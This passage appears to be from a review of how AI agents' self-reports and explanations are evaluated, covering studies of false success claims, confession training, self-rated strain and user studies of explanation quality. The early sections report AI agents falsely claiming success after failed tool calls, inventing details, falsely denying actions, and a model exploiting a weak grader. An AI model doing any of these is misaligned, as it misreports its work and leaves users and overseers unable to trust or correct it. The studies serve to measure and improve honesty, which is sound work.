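An agent can report the same events differently depending on its instructions. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 situations in which a tool call had already failed, for instance because an attachment was missing. Each model responded to each situation twice under each of three sets of instructions, giving 3,600 responses for people to score.

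| Instructions | Claimed an unsupported success | Invented details | Gave a useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The failed call was identical in all three conditions, so a model's rate of false reports means little without the instructions it was given. The rate also depended on the user's request. Under the basic instructions, the three models tested first falsely reported success 85% of the time when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and close to 0% of the time when the request was neutral. These forced choices made up a fifth of the situations but accounted for 17 percentage points of those models' average false-success rate of 28.5%.

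The fall to 0.8% is large, but every tool call in the experiment had failed, so a model that always reported failure would have made no false claims of success. The test therefore can't show whether the strictest instructions also lead agents to deny work they have done. Zhu and colleagues do not report inter-rater agreement, and the annotators could recognise the third condition from its format.

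An evaluator can also question the agent after it has finished, but the answer may also be false. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to answer such questions better. After giving its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking is asked for a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting a fault.

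In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the lengths right, then stated in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, that the model broke an instruction and did not confess. As worded, this is a share of all responses, not of violations. The share of violations that the model did not confess therefore depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of its responses, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

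The training does not require anyone to know whether the model complied. OpenAI assumes that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. In one experiment, a weak, easily fooled model graded both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse as the model being trained learned to exploit the grader, while the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. Most of the violations that the confessions missed were ones the model had not recognised. An agent that wrongly believes it ran the tests will not confess to skipping them, so confessions still need checking against the log. They also cover only whether the model complied, not why it acted as it did.

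### Changing only the wording

Some self-reports, such as an agent's statement that it is stuck or confident, cannot be checked against a log. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports change when the situation stays the same but its description changes. Four models, each from a different developer, had to submit data that would pass a validation check, but the task was impossible because the system rejected every submission with a new requirement. With each tool call, the model had to describe its state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

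In one condition, the model could also call a tool that supposedly reset its "internal processing state" and relieved "strain or resistance". In the other, it could call a tool that supposedly checked the system's status. Neither tool affected the task. Each time the model used the tool, it gave a rating, which Szeider compared with the rating at the next call.

| Model | Change after the "reset" tool | Change after the status tool |
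|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the models used the reset tool. To find out which words mattered, Szeider kept the tool's soothing description but made its reply neutral, and the ratings fell just as much (by 1.29 points). Telling the models to treat the language about strain as cosmetic did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to tell whether the effect remained.

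Szeider concludes that all four models fail the test. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5.1, because the difference between its two tools was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The models also chose when to call a tool, and may have done so when their ratings were unusually high, in which case the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. The status tool partly controls for this, but Claude and Gemini used it only about ten times each.

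Szeider also points out that the description may have changed the model's internal state, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, and that the model may have reported this change faithfully. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to progress on the task. The ratings are weak evidence about whether the models would misreport their actions, but Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on reports of actions, and those reports also changed with the wording.

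### Are the existing tests suited to self-explanations?

For an agent's reasons, evaluators have to fall back on tests that change the input or ask someone to predict the agent. In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that most existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations, because they rest on three assumptions that LLMs violate:

- *Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.* But one LLM can give different answers and different explanations when it receives the same input twice.
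- *A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.* But removing a comma can change an LLM's answer.
- *Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.* But an LLM may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. It may still label a text as positive after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling.

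The first two objections are reasons to improve the controls rather than abandon the tests. Researchers can run each input many times and compare the effect of removing a stated reason with the effect of removing a comma. The third objection partly supports the tests. If a model says that certain words determined its answer but gives the same answer without them, its explanation is in doubt, as Herrewijnen and colleagues accept. The unchanged answer doesn't prove the explanation false, because a backup cause could have produced it once the words were removed.

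Herrewijnen and colleagues also have to account for the finding by Mayne and colleagues that self-explanations helped observers predict a model's other decisions for all 18 models tested. Random variation in a model's answers makes prediction harder, so it is unlikely to have produced a consistent improvement. Artificial text is also a less likely cause, because most of the changed inputs were real records. In a footnote, Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude such tests of simulatability because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, but their objections hardly affect these tests.

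The finding shows that the explanations contain information about how the model will behave, which the paper's summary of the evidence, "questionably faithful", leaves out. It does not show that the explanations are faithful, since another model's explanation gave most of the same benefit.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether people can act on them, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, so users would still need a way to tell which explanations are faithful. When an agent makes claims about what it did, the log can often be used to check them. None of the three objections applies to this check, because the evaluator compares one report with the record of the run it describes.

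## What do users' ratings measure, and do they track understanding?

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to show it to people and ask what they think of it. What they report about their own satisfaction, understanding, trust or preference is a *subjective measure*. An *objective measure* is a score on a task with a right answer, such as predicting the agent's next action. Some studies have taken both measures from the same people, so we can check whether users who say they understand an agent really do.

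### Rating the frog's reasons

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) continued the earlier work on *Frogger*. They collected over 2,000 remarks from 60 people who explained their moves while playing, and trained a neural network to write similar remarks, or *rationales*. Another 128 people then watched five short videos in which the frog made a move. Each video came with three unlabelled rationales for the move:

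- The *candidate* rationale came from the network.
- The *random* rationale was any remark from the players' collection.
- The *exemplary* rationale was the player's remark that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move.

Participants rated their agreement with four statements (*Likert items*) about each rationale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements were that the rationale made them confident in the character's ability, looked human-made, adequately justified the action, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

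Half of the participants rated rationales from the narrow-view version of the network described earlier, and the other half rated rationales from the whole-screen version. Both versions scored well above the random rationales on all four items, and below the exemplary ones. The researchers acknowledge that the random baseline is easy to beat. A random rationale might mention a log when the frog is on the road, so the result mainly shows that the network's text suited the scene.

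The exemplary rationales were a more demanding comparison, but the same rationales scored lower beside the whole-screen candidates than beside the narrow-view ones. The researchers think participants were probably rating the three texts relative to each other. If so, an average rating of 4 in this study means little outside it.

These ratings could not test faithfulness, because participants saw only a move and its rationale, not how the move was chosen. The moves in the videos came from human players, so there was no policy for the rationales to be faithful to. Participants could still agree that a rationale had helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did".

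Participants' written comments give some idea of what they were judging instead. When rating understanding, some asked whether they would have given the same reasons. Someone who expects a rescuer to clear rubble first would therefore rate the false rubble explanation of the exploring engineer highly. Participants also interpreted human-likeness differently. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought that only a human could write without errors.

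In a second study, a *pairwise preference* test, 65 people compared the two kinds of rationale directly. When asked which made them more confident in the agent, 48 chose the whole-screen rationales and 15 the narrow-view ones. The split was similar for a hypothetical robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Participants liked the whole-screen rationales for their detail and apparent long-term planning. But the agent the researchers trained had only the narrow view. If they had used the generators to explain that agent, people would probably have preferred the rationales that could cite things the agent never saw.

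### What a satisfaction scale adds

Answers to a single Likert item depend heavily on its wording, so researchers often add up the answers to several items. The best-known set for explanations is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Users rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as that they understand from the explanation how the tool works, that the explanation has sufficient detail, or that it tells them how to use the tool. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system.

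They started with nine items and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped an item about irrelevant details, which many found confusing. They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic measures how far the answers to different items rise and fall together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σv_i / v_total)

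Here k is the number of items, v_i is the variance of the scores on item i, and v_total is the variance of the total score. Alpha is 0 if the items are unrelated, because their variances then add up to v_total, and 1 if the scores on all items rise and fall by the same amount. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but that could be understanding, liking for the prose, or goodwill towards the tool.

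To test whether the scale can tell good explanations from bad, eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Experts had written the good versions, and the researchers had written deliberately bad ones. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not quite statistically significant with so few raters. (Eight five-point items add up to at most 40, so the raters probably used all nine.)

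The scale has no item on whether the explanation itself is true, although one item covers whether it says how accurate the *tool* is. One of the bad explanations says that computers forecast a hurricane's path by looking up the path that earlier hurricanes from the same place took most often. This is wrong, but it is clear and specific, and someone who knows nothing about forecasting could reasonably find it satisfying.

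Hoffman and colleagues intended the scale to be used alongside other measures. They provide a checklist of similar yes-or-no questions for independent experts, who can judge an explanation before any user sees it. In their model of how explanations work, a satisfying explanation helps the user form a good mental model of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They call these links a hypothesis and recommend measuring each stage separately. Researchers who report only satisfaction are assuming the hypothesis is true.

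Later studies often change the scale's wording, length or number of answer options to suit their experiments. This is reasonable, but it means their scores are not comparable with each other.

### The same people or different people?

In a *within-subject* design, each participant sees every kind of explanation. In a *between-subject* design, each participant sees only one kind, and researchers compare the groups.

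Within-subject designs, in which each user rates every explanation, are less affected by differences in how people use a rating scale. Suppose a lenient user would give explanation A a 5 and explanation B a 4, while a strict user would give them a 3 and a 2. If each user rates both, the study shows that both prefer A by one point. If the strict user rates only A and the lenient user only B, B scores higher, 4 to 3. A large between-subject study averages out these differences between users, but it needs many more participants. If users' ratings of the two explanations have a correlation of 0.5, it needs four times as many to estimate the difference equally precisely.

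In a within-subject design, one explanation can affect how participants rate another. The exemplary *Frogger* rationales received lower ratings because of the rationales shown beside them. Order can also matter if participants get tired or judge everything against the first example. Researchers therefore *counterbalance* the order, so that half of the participants see explanation A first and half see B first. This stops order effects from favouring one explanation, provided that seeing A first affects ratings of B about as much as seeing B first affects ratings of A.

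Even with counterbalancing, someone who learns from explanation A that the engineer is exploring will still know it when answering questions about explanation B. A between-subject design is therefore usually safer for testing knowledge of a particular agent. It is also closer to normal use, since an operator rarely gets two explanations of the same action side by side.

### A clear preference without a clear gain

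Admoni and colleagues used both designs to test SySLLM, which writes summaries of an agent's policy. Experts had already checked these summaries. The researchers compared them with HIGHLIGHTS, an established method that selects 20 moments from an agent's runs and joins them into a video. They recruited 200 people online and analysed responses from 192, excluding those who failed an attention check or finished in less time than the videos took to play.

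In the first task, participants watched two minutes of an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door. They then saw both summaries, in counterbalanced order, and rated each on seven-point items adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale. The text summary scored higher on every item. When asked which summary was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% chose the text.

In the second task, which was between-subject, participants saw a text or video summary and had to decide which of three 20-second videos showed the agent it described. The three questions covered an agent that headed for its goal, one that acted at random and one that reacted only to nearby objects. Both groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly on any question (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). People who read the text were significantly more confident on the last question,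 though not significantly more accurate.

The researchers describe accuracy with the text as equal or better, but the data don't support either claim very firmly. With about 96 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is roughly 13 percentage points, so the text could have been noticeably better or worse. The tasks also overlapped: everyone had seen both summaries of one of the three agents before the matching task, so the video group had already read the text for one question. This would tend to hide a real difference.

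Matching is also an imperfect test of understanding, because a person can match two videos by how the movements look without being able to say what the agent is doing. Someone who reads the text must first work out from the description what to expect. The text group may therefore have learned more about the agent than its scores suggest. A fairer test might have been to ask both groups what the agent would do in a new room.

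The participants' comments suggest that they also liked the text because they didn't have to interpret the agent's behaviour themselves. One wrote that the video depended on their own interpretation, whereas the information in the text was "objective". Another wrote, "I identified many strategies and code that the agent is using". But the text summaries were also interpretations, which GPT-4 Turbo had written from a log of the agent's behaviour without seeing any code. Some participants seem to have mistaken them for a report of the agent's internal workings.

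### Naming Ms. Pacman's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of ratings and scores in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play the arcade game *Ms. Pacman*, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and then ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision and had to say which of the four goals the agent was pursuing.

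The researchers chose this task because these agents are trained to maximise reward over a whole game, so knowing the next move may tell a user little about what the agent is trying to achieve. They compared four kinds of explanation:

- a *training video* of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a *reward forecast*, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps
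- a *next-action sentence* that states what the agent will do next
- a *heat map* of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action

Each of 100 participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. They then rated how confident they had been, how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation had helped them understand it. The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

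| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action sentence | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. With 400 answers, results between about 21% and 29% are consistent with guessing, so the next-action sentence and the heat map may have given people no information about the goal. Participants rated their understanding almost as highly with the next-action sentence (3.50) as with the training video (3.56), although their accuracy was 24 points lower with the sentence. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and some people may have been rating how well they understood the sentence itself. The reward forecast got the lowest average ratings for understanding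 but the second-highest accuracy.

Most of the reward forecast's advantage came from one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life expected negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs, and 50.5% of their answers for it were correct. On the other three goals they averaged about 30%. Accuracy with the next-action sentence also depended on the goal. It reached 46.5% for the agent that tried to survive, but participants chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, whatever the agent was doing. As with the rubble-first engineer, people can identify an agent's goal correctly because it is the one they would have assumed anyway.

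Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reported measures can't show whether an explanation works, because users' ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. The lack of correlation is partly due to the test having only four questions. A person who can identify the goal half of the time will get at most one question right in about 31% of attempts, and at least three right just as often. Even a rating that reflected this person's ability exactly would therefore match their score only loosely. The comparison between kinds of explanation is stronger evidence because it averages over all 400 answers.

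Participants' confidence in individual answers sometimes tracked their accuracy. With the training video, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones (leaving out the five answers marked "very unconfident"). With the next-action sentence, participants were confident or very confident in 220 answers, but only about 28% of these were right. People could apparently judge which of their answers were likely to be right when the explanation contained useful evidence, but did not notice when it contained none.

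The training video also shows the agent in action, so a viewer may see it chase a ghost. That advantage has little to do with explaining. The researchers add that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and that the survey had no attention checks after the introduction. Both problems would push accuracy towards 25%, so better instructions might have raised accuracy most for the less familiar kinds of explanation.

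### When ratings and scores rise together

Some studies have found that ratings and performance improve together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) worked with teams of agents that have no central controller and act on what each can see nearby. Such a team can complete its tasks in a different order from run to run. Their system identifies which tasks always come before others and which only sometimes do, and fills in a template such as "task B *may* need to be completed".

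In one study, 21 people answered questions about a search-and-rescue team, using both these explanations and ones from an older single-agent method that the researchers had adapted. The questions were about when the agents would do a task, why they had not done it, and what they would do next. Participants answered significantly more questions of each type correctly with the new explanations. They also rated them higher on all seven items from the satisfaction scale, including understanding and trust.

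The same paper contains a study that fits the more common pattern. Twenty people each used two kinds of explanation, in counterbalanced order: a table of assignments and ordering rules for the whole team, and a set of flowcharts, one for each agent. On average, they answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the table and 3.1 with the flowcharts. But only one of the seven ratings, completeness, was significantly higher for the table (p = 0.04). Even that difference may be due to chance, because seven independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time if there were no real differences.

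Before asking for ratings, the researchers told participants how many questions they had answered correctly. This could have made the ratings follow the scores, since people may give more credit to a method when they know they did well with it, but it evidently had little effect. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the flowcharts looked familiar, and this may have made up for their being less useful. With only 20 participants, the study could also have missed moderate differences in the ratings.

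In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) also found that both measures improved. In a version of the survival game Crafter, an agent had to make coffee from a fictional recipe with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. The agent failed because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. All 70 participants watched the failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly.

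Participants had to identify both the object and what had happened to it, with 16 possible combinations. Those with the extra pictures were right 64.9% of the time, and those without them 26.5%. The group with the extra pictures was also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and found the task less demanding. The study was between-subject, so no one compared the two versions, and both groups rated the same thing, an "error report".

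The results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Singh and colleagues compared an explanation with none, and Boggess and colleagues' older method left out the uncertain conditions that participants needed to answer the questions. People could probably feel that something was missing in both cases. The next-action sentence in *Ms. Pacman* was clear and complete for what it covered, so users had no such hint. Ratings may therefore track understanding when users can tell that the weaker explanation has left them stuck, but not when it leaves them with a wrong or empty answer that feels adequate. None of these studies tested this directly.

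In both successful cases, the better explanations also came from a reliable source. Fixed rules produced one set from recorded runs, and a model trained alongside the agent produced the other. Neither study included fluent but false explanations, the kind whose ratings would be most likely to mislead.

### Predicting an AI and making a decision

An objective task can also mislead if it differs from what users will do in practice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, using a simulated AI assistant rather than an agent. The assistant judged from a photo whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

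In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a *proxy task* that stands in for the real one. In another, 65 people made the decision themselves with the AI's advice and explanations. All of them saw both kinds of explanation. Each pair of figures in the table lists the result for the similar meals first, then for the ingredients.

| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
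|---|---|---|
| Preferred this explanation | 62% / 38% | 37% / 63% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 / 3.40 | 3.44 / 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI made an error | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

The preference reversed when people had to make the decision themselves. They preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals. Choosing an explanation by preference in that experiment would have meant choosing the one that led to more mistakes. Accuracy on the prediction task did not favour the worse explanation, but it also did not show the 15-point difference that appeared when people made the decision.

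Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. People predicting the AI's output have to study the explanation, but people making their own decision can glance at it and accept the advice. An ingredient list takes more work to check, and may also make the AI look more competent. When the researchers asked another 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as participants had in the prediction task. The sample was small and mostly graduate students, but the result suggests that asking people to explain their reasoning can change what they prefer. The *Frogger* study required participants to justify their ratings in writing, so its results may partly reflect closer reading than the rationales would normally get.

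The simulatability tests described earlier are proxy tasks in this sense when people take them. They measure what a user can learn from an explanation when the task requires careful reading, but not whether an operator who is busy with something else will read it or what the operator will do afterwards.

Heinrich and colleagues compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement-learning agents. The results for perceived usefulness depended on whether people were trying to predict the agent's behaviour or to understand it. Ratings of usefulness are therefore hard to interpret unless the question specifies what the explanation is meant to be useful for.

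### Which task suits which use

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation*, argue that subjective ratings measure only users' opinions, and call for tasks based on what people can observe and do. They focus on debugging an agent and working with one as a team. The tasks in the studies above suit different versions of these uses, and each task has a weakness.

| What the user needs to do | Suitable task | How a high or low score can mislead |
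|---|---|---|
| Work beside the agent | Predict its next action | People can predict correctly for the wrong reason |
| Tell several agents apart | Match a summary to an agent | Two videos can simply look alike |
| Check what training has taught the agent | Name its goal | People tend to guess the sensible goal |
| Find the cause of a failure | Say what changed in the environment | The task covers only failures that the researchers set up |
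| Decide when to overrule the agent | Make the decision with its advice | The score hides over-reliance if the agent is rarely wrong |
| Choose to read explanations at all | Rate them or choose between them | People can like a false explanation |

Ratings are the right measure for the last of these uses. An operator who finds explanations tedious will stop reading them, however faithful they are, and only users can say whether they are tedious. Pairwise preferences detect small differences of this kind better than separate ratings do, but they don't show whether either explanation is good.

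For the other uses, the choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of task. When Buçinca and colleagues' AI gave correct advice, people were right 78% of the time with the similar meals and 81% with the ingredients, which was not a significant difference. The similar meals helped more than the ingredients only in the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong. A study that asks people to name an agent's goal similarly needs some agents with unexpected goals, like the exploring engineer's.

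## Can users tell when an explanation is false?

People can like a false explanation, but this would matter less if they could also recognise it as false. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can do so in two studies of their search-and-rescue explanations. Both times they concluded that people either do not notice false statements or do not mind them. However, the two studies' results differ on other points, and the evidence about detection is weaker than that conclusion suggests.

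### Choosing the more helpful explanation

In the 2023 study, 40 people gave 1,106 answers. For each answer, Zhang and colleagues showed the participant an agent's move, what happened next, and two explanations. The participant said which explanation was more helpful for understanding the agent's behaviour, or that they were equally helpful. One was always GPT-4's explanation from the decision path. The other came from one of three sources:

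- GPT-4, using sampled states and actions
- a template that listed the conditions on the decision path
- an expert who knew the agent's policy

Participants significantly preferred the decision-path explanations to the sample-based ones and to the template. They did not prefer the expert's explanations to the decision-path ones, and the researchers concluded that the decision-path explanations were as helpful as an expert's. Zhang and colleagues had published a smaller study of 32 people earlier that year, which they described as exploratory. Its results for the template and the expert were the same.

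About half of the sample-based explanations contained a hallucination, but participants liked these about as much as the rest. The researchers suggest that participants either did not notice the hallucinations or did not find the explanations less helpful because of them. The ratings may also have been similar because both groups included false explanations. A false account of the agent's intent did not always count as a hallucination, so many of the explanations classed as free of hallucinations probably gave a false reason too.

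### Predicting the next move

The 2025 study had 29 participants, mostly university students, who did two tasks. In the prediction task, they watched an animation of an agent and predicted its next move. They then read one explanation, marked any incorrect information in it, and predicted again. In the preference task, they saw two explanations and the agent's later moves, marked errors of fact or reasoning in each explanation, and rated on a five-point scale which was more helpful.

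| Decision-path explanation compared with | Preference, 2023 | Preference, 2025 | Prediction, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-based explanation | Decision path preferred | No significant difference | Decision path better |
| Template | Decision path preferred | Decision path preferred | Decision path better |
| Expert's explanation | Expert not preferred | Expert preferred | No significant difference |
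| No explanation | Not tested | Not tested | Decision path better |

Zhang and colleagues report the prediction results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct prediction are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and an odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. For someone who starts at 40% accuracy, an odds ratio of 4 means a rise to about 73%, and one of 14 means a rise to about 90%.

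In the main text, the odds ratios in favour of the decision path are 14.15 against samples, 18.14 against the template and 4.01 against no explanation. In the appendix, they are 14.15 against no explanation, 18.14 against samples and 4.01 against the template. The appendix is more likely to be right. Participants made a prediction before seeing each explanation, so there were about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one kind. The comparison with no explanation therefore has the most data and should have the smallest standard error, and 14.15 is the odds ratio with the smallest standard error.

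The decision path did best whether the main text or the appendix is right, but the results for the other explanations depend on which is correct. If the main text is right, the sample-based explanations and the template left people worse at predicting than no explanation. If the appendix is right, the template helped and the sample-based explanations made little difference. The effect sizes are also uncertain, since even the smallest ratio, 4.01, has a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 10.9.

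Participants in the prediction task were told to predict the agent's move "based on the explanation provided", so anyone following the instructions would have used a false explanation even if they doubted it. The task therefore measured whether an explanation pointed to the right move, but not whether participants would have rejected a false one.

### As good as an expert?

Sample size could explain why the 2025 study found no significant preference for decision-path explanations over sample-based ones. That comparison used 81 answers, whereas the 2023 study had about 370 per comparison if its answers were evenly divided. A 55–45 split would be significant in the researchers' one-sided test with 370 answers but not with 81, so the two studies may have found the same modest preference. Still, the 2025 result for sample-based explanations does not support the claim in the paper's introduction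 that people preferred decision-path explanations to those from the baseline methods.

Sample size can't explain the result for the expert, because only the smaller study found a difference. The most obvious change is that participants in 2025 had to look for errors in both explanations before choosing. The training slides also warned them that an explanation might give the wrong reason. Closer reading may have favoured the expert, whose explanations contained no hallucinations. The studies also used different response scales and participants, so the cause is hard to isolate.

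The 2023 result was not good evidence that the explanations were as helpful as an expert's. A test that finds no significant preference may have missed one, and the 2025 study then found one. The part of the claim that remains is that people predicted about as well with either type of explanation. This rests on 16 pairs of predictions in which one was right and the other wrong. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a 10–6 split. With so few pairs, the true share of such cases favouring the type that did better in the study could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. To support a claim of equality, the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then collect enough answers to rule it out.

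The 2025 results are another case where preference did not match usefulness. People predicted much better with the decision-path explanations than with the sample-based ones but did not clearly prefer them.

### Could participants spot the hallucinations?

According to the 2025 paper, participants "were unable to detect hallucinated information". The evidence is a regression that tests whether participants were more likely to mark an explanation as false if it contained a hallucination. The odds were higher for explanations with hallucinations, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.609).

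A 95% interval shows how little this result rules out. The regression coefficient, which is the logarithm of the odds ratio, was 0.482 with a standard error of 0.942. The interval for the coefficient is

0.482 ± 1.96 × 0.942 = −1.364 to 2.328

Converting both ends back to odds ratios gives

e^−1.364 ≈ 0.26 to e^2.328 ≈ 10.3

Suppose participants wrongly marked 20% of the explanations that had no hallucination. At an odds ratio of 0.26, they would have marked only 6% of those that had one, which is worse than marking at random. At an odds ratio of 10.3, they would have marked 72%, which most people would call good detection. The data are compatible with both, and with no ability to detect hallucinations. If the regression did not account for each person giving several answers, the correct interval is wider.

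The standard error is so large that the odds ratio would have had to exceed about 6.3 to be significant. The study probably had very few cases of at least one kind, such as hallucinations that participants marked. If people mark 50% of false explanations and 20% of true ones, a dedicated test would need only about 40 judgments of each, all from different people, to detect the difference four times out of five.

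The marks are also hard to interpret. In the prediction task, participants could not see what the agent did next, so the instructions told them not to look for wrong reasoning. The regression combined those marks with marks from the preference task, where participants did look for wrong reasoning. Participants also marked errors in the template explanations, which contained no hallucinations. Those who did so tended to like the decision-path explanations shown beside them less, perhaps because both types of explanation based their claims on the same decision path.

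One result in the appendix suggests that participants did respond to hallucinations. When a decision-path explanation contained one, they were less likely to prefer it to the template (odds ratio 0.35, p = 0.037). The other three such tests were not significant, so this result may be due to chance, but it gives some reason to doubt the claim that participants could not detect hallucinations.

Zhang and colleagues recommend preventing hallucinations rather than relying on users to catch them. This is sensible advice even if users catch half of them, but the study can't establish how many they catch.

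### Accepting an explanation that fits another agent

In interviews after the 2025 study, some participants said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but had still rated it as equally good or better. They said it could have been correct for an agent with a different policy. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people tend to be too generous in accepting explanations.

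These participants had detected the error, so training them to spot errors would not have helped. They seem to have judged whether the explanation was a reasonable account of such a move, and the false rubble explanation of the exploring engineer would easily pass that test. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking whether an explanation was "reasonable given agent behavior". It would be more direct to ask whether this agent moved for the stated reason, and to allow "can't tell" as an answer.

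The paper does not say how many participants reasoned this way, so the interviews show only that it happens. Because it does happen, a preference for a false explanation does not prove that the person believed it.

### Asking the explainer questions

A user could ask for more detail if an explanation seems wrong. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues gave ten people explanations of several moves and five minutes to discuss each explanation with GPT-4. In a total of 40 responses, the participants then said whether the conversation had helped them understand the agent or the first explanation had been enough.

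Participants mostly found the first explanation sufficient for rubble-first agents, but they found the conversation helpful for exploring agents, whose behaviour they did not expect. They asked for clarification and shorter explanations, and they asked what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A pilot with five people and 20 responses showed the same pattern.

The participants reported whether the conversation helped, but nobody tested whether they understood the agent better afterwards. GPT-4 could also add little beyond the decision path it had already explained. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' pilot, a user asked why a medic had ignored a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 replied that the victim might be missing from the observation, or that the medic had not considered the victim, which could be a flaw in the medic's decision-making. The second guess was close to correct,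 but the user had no way to choose between the two.

Users also ask follow-up questions only when an explanation surprises them. A user who expects rescuers to clear rubble has no reason to question a false explanation that a rescuer is clearing rubble. Conversation may therefore help users less with false explanations that sound right than with true ones that sound odd.

### Which sentence mattered?

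People may also misread a language model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), nine participants thought ChatGPT's responses included somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a model's reasoning influenced later parts. They removed one sentence at a time from two models' reasoning on simple maths problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, picking the one influential sentence out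 of four in each.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer did not help. The most popular answer was correct on 40% of the questions. Participants scored 38% on questions about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on questions about Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that some wrong options were particularly tempting.

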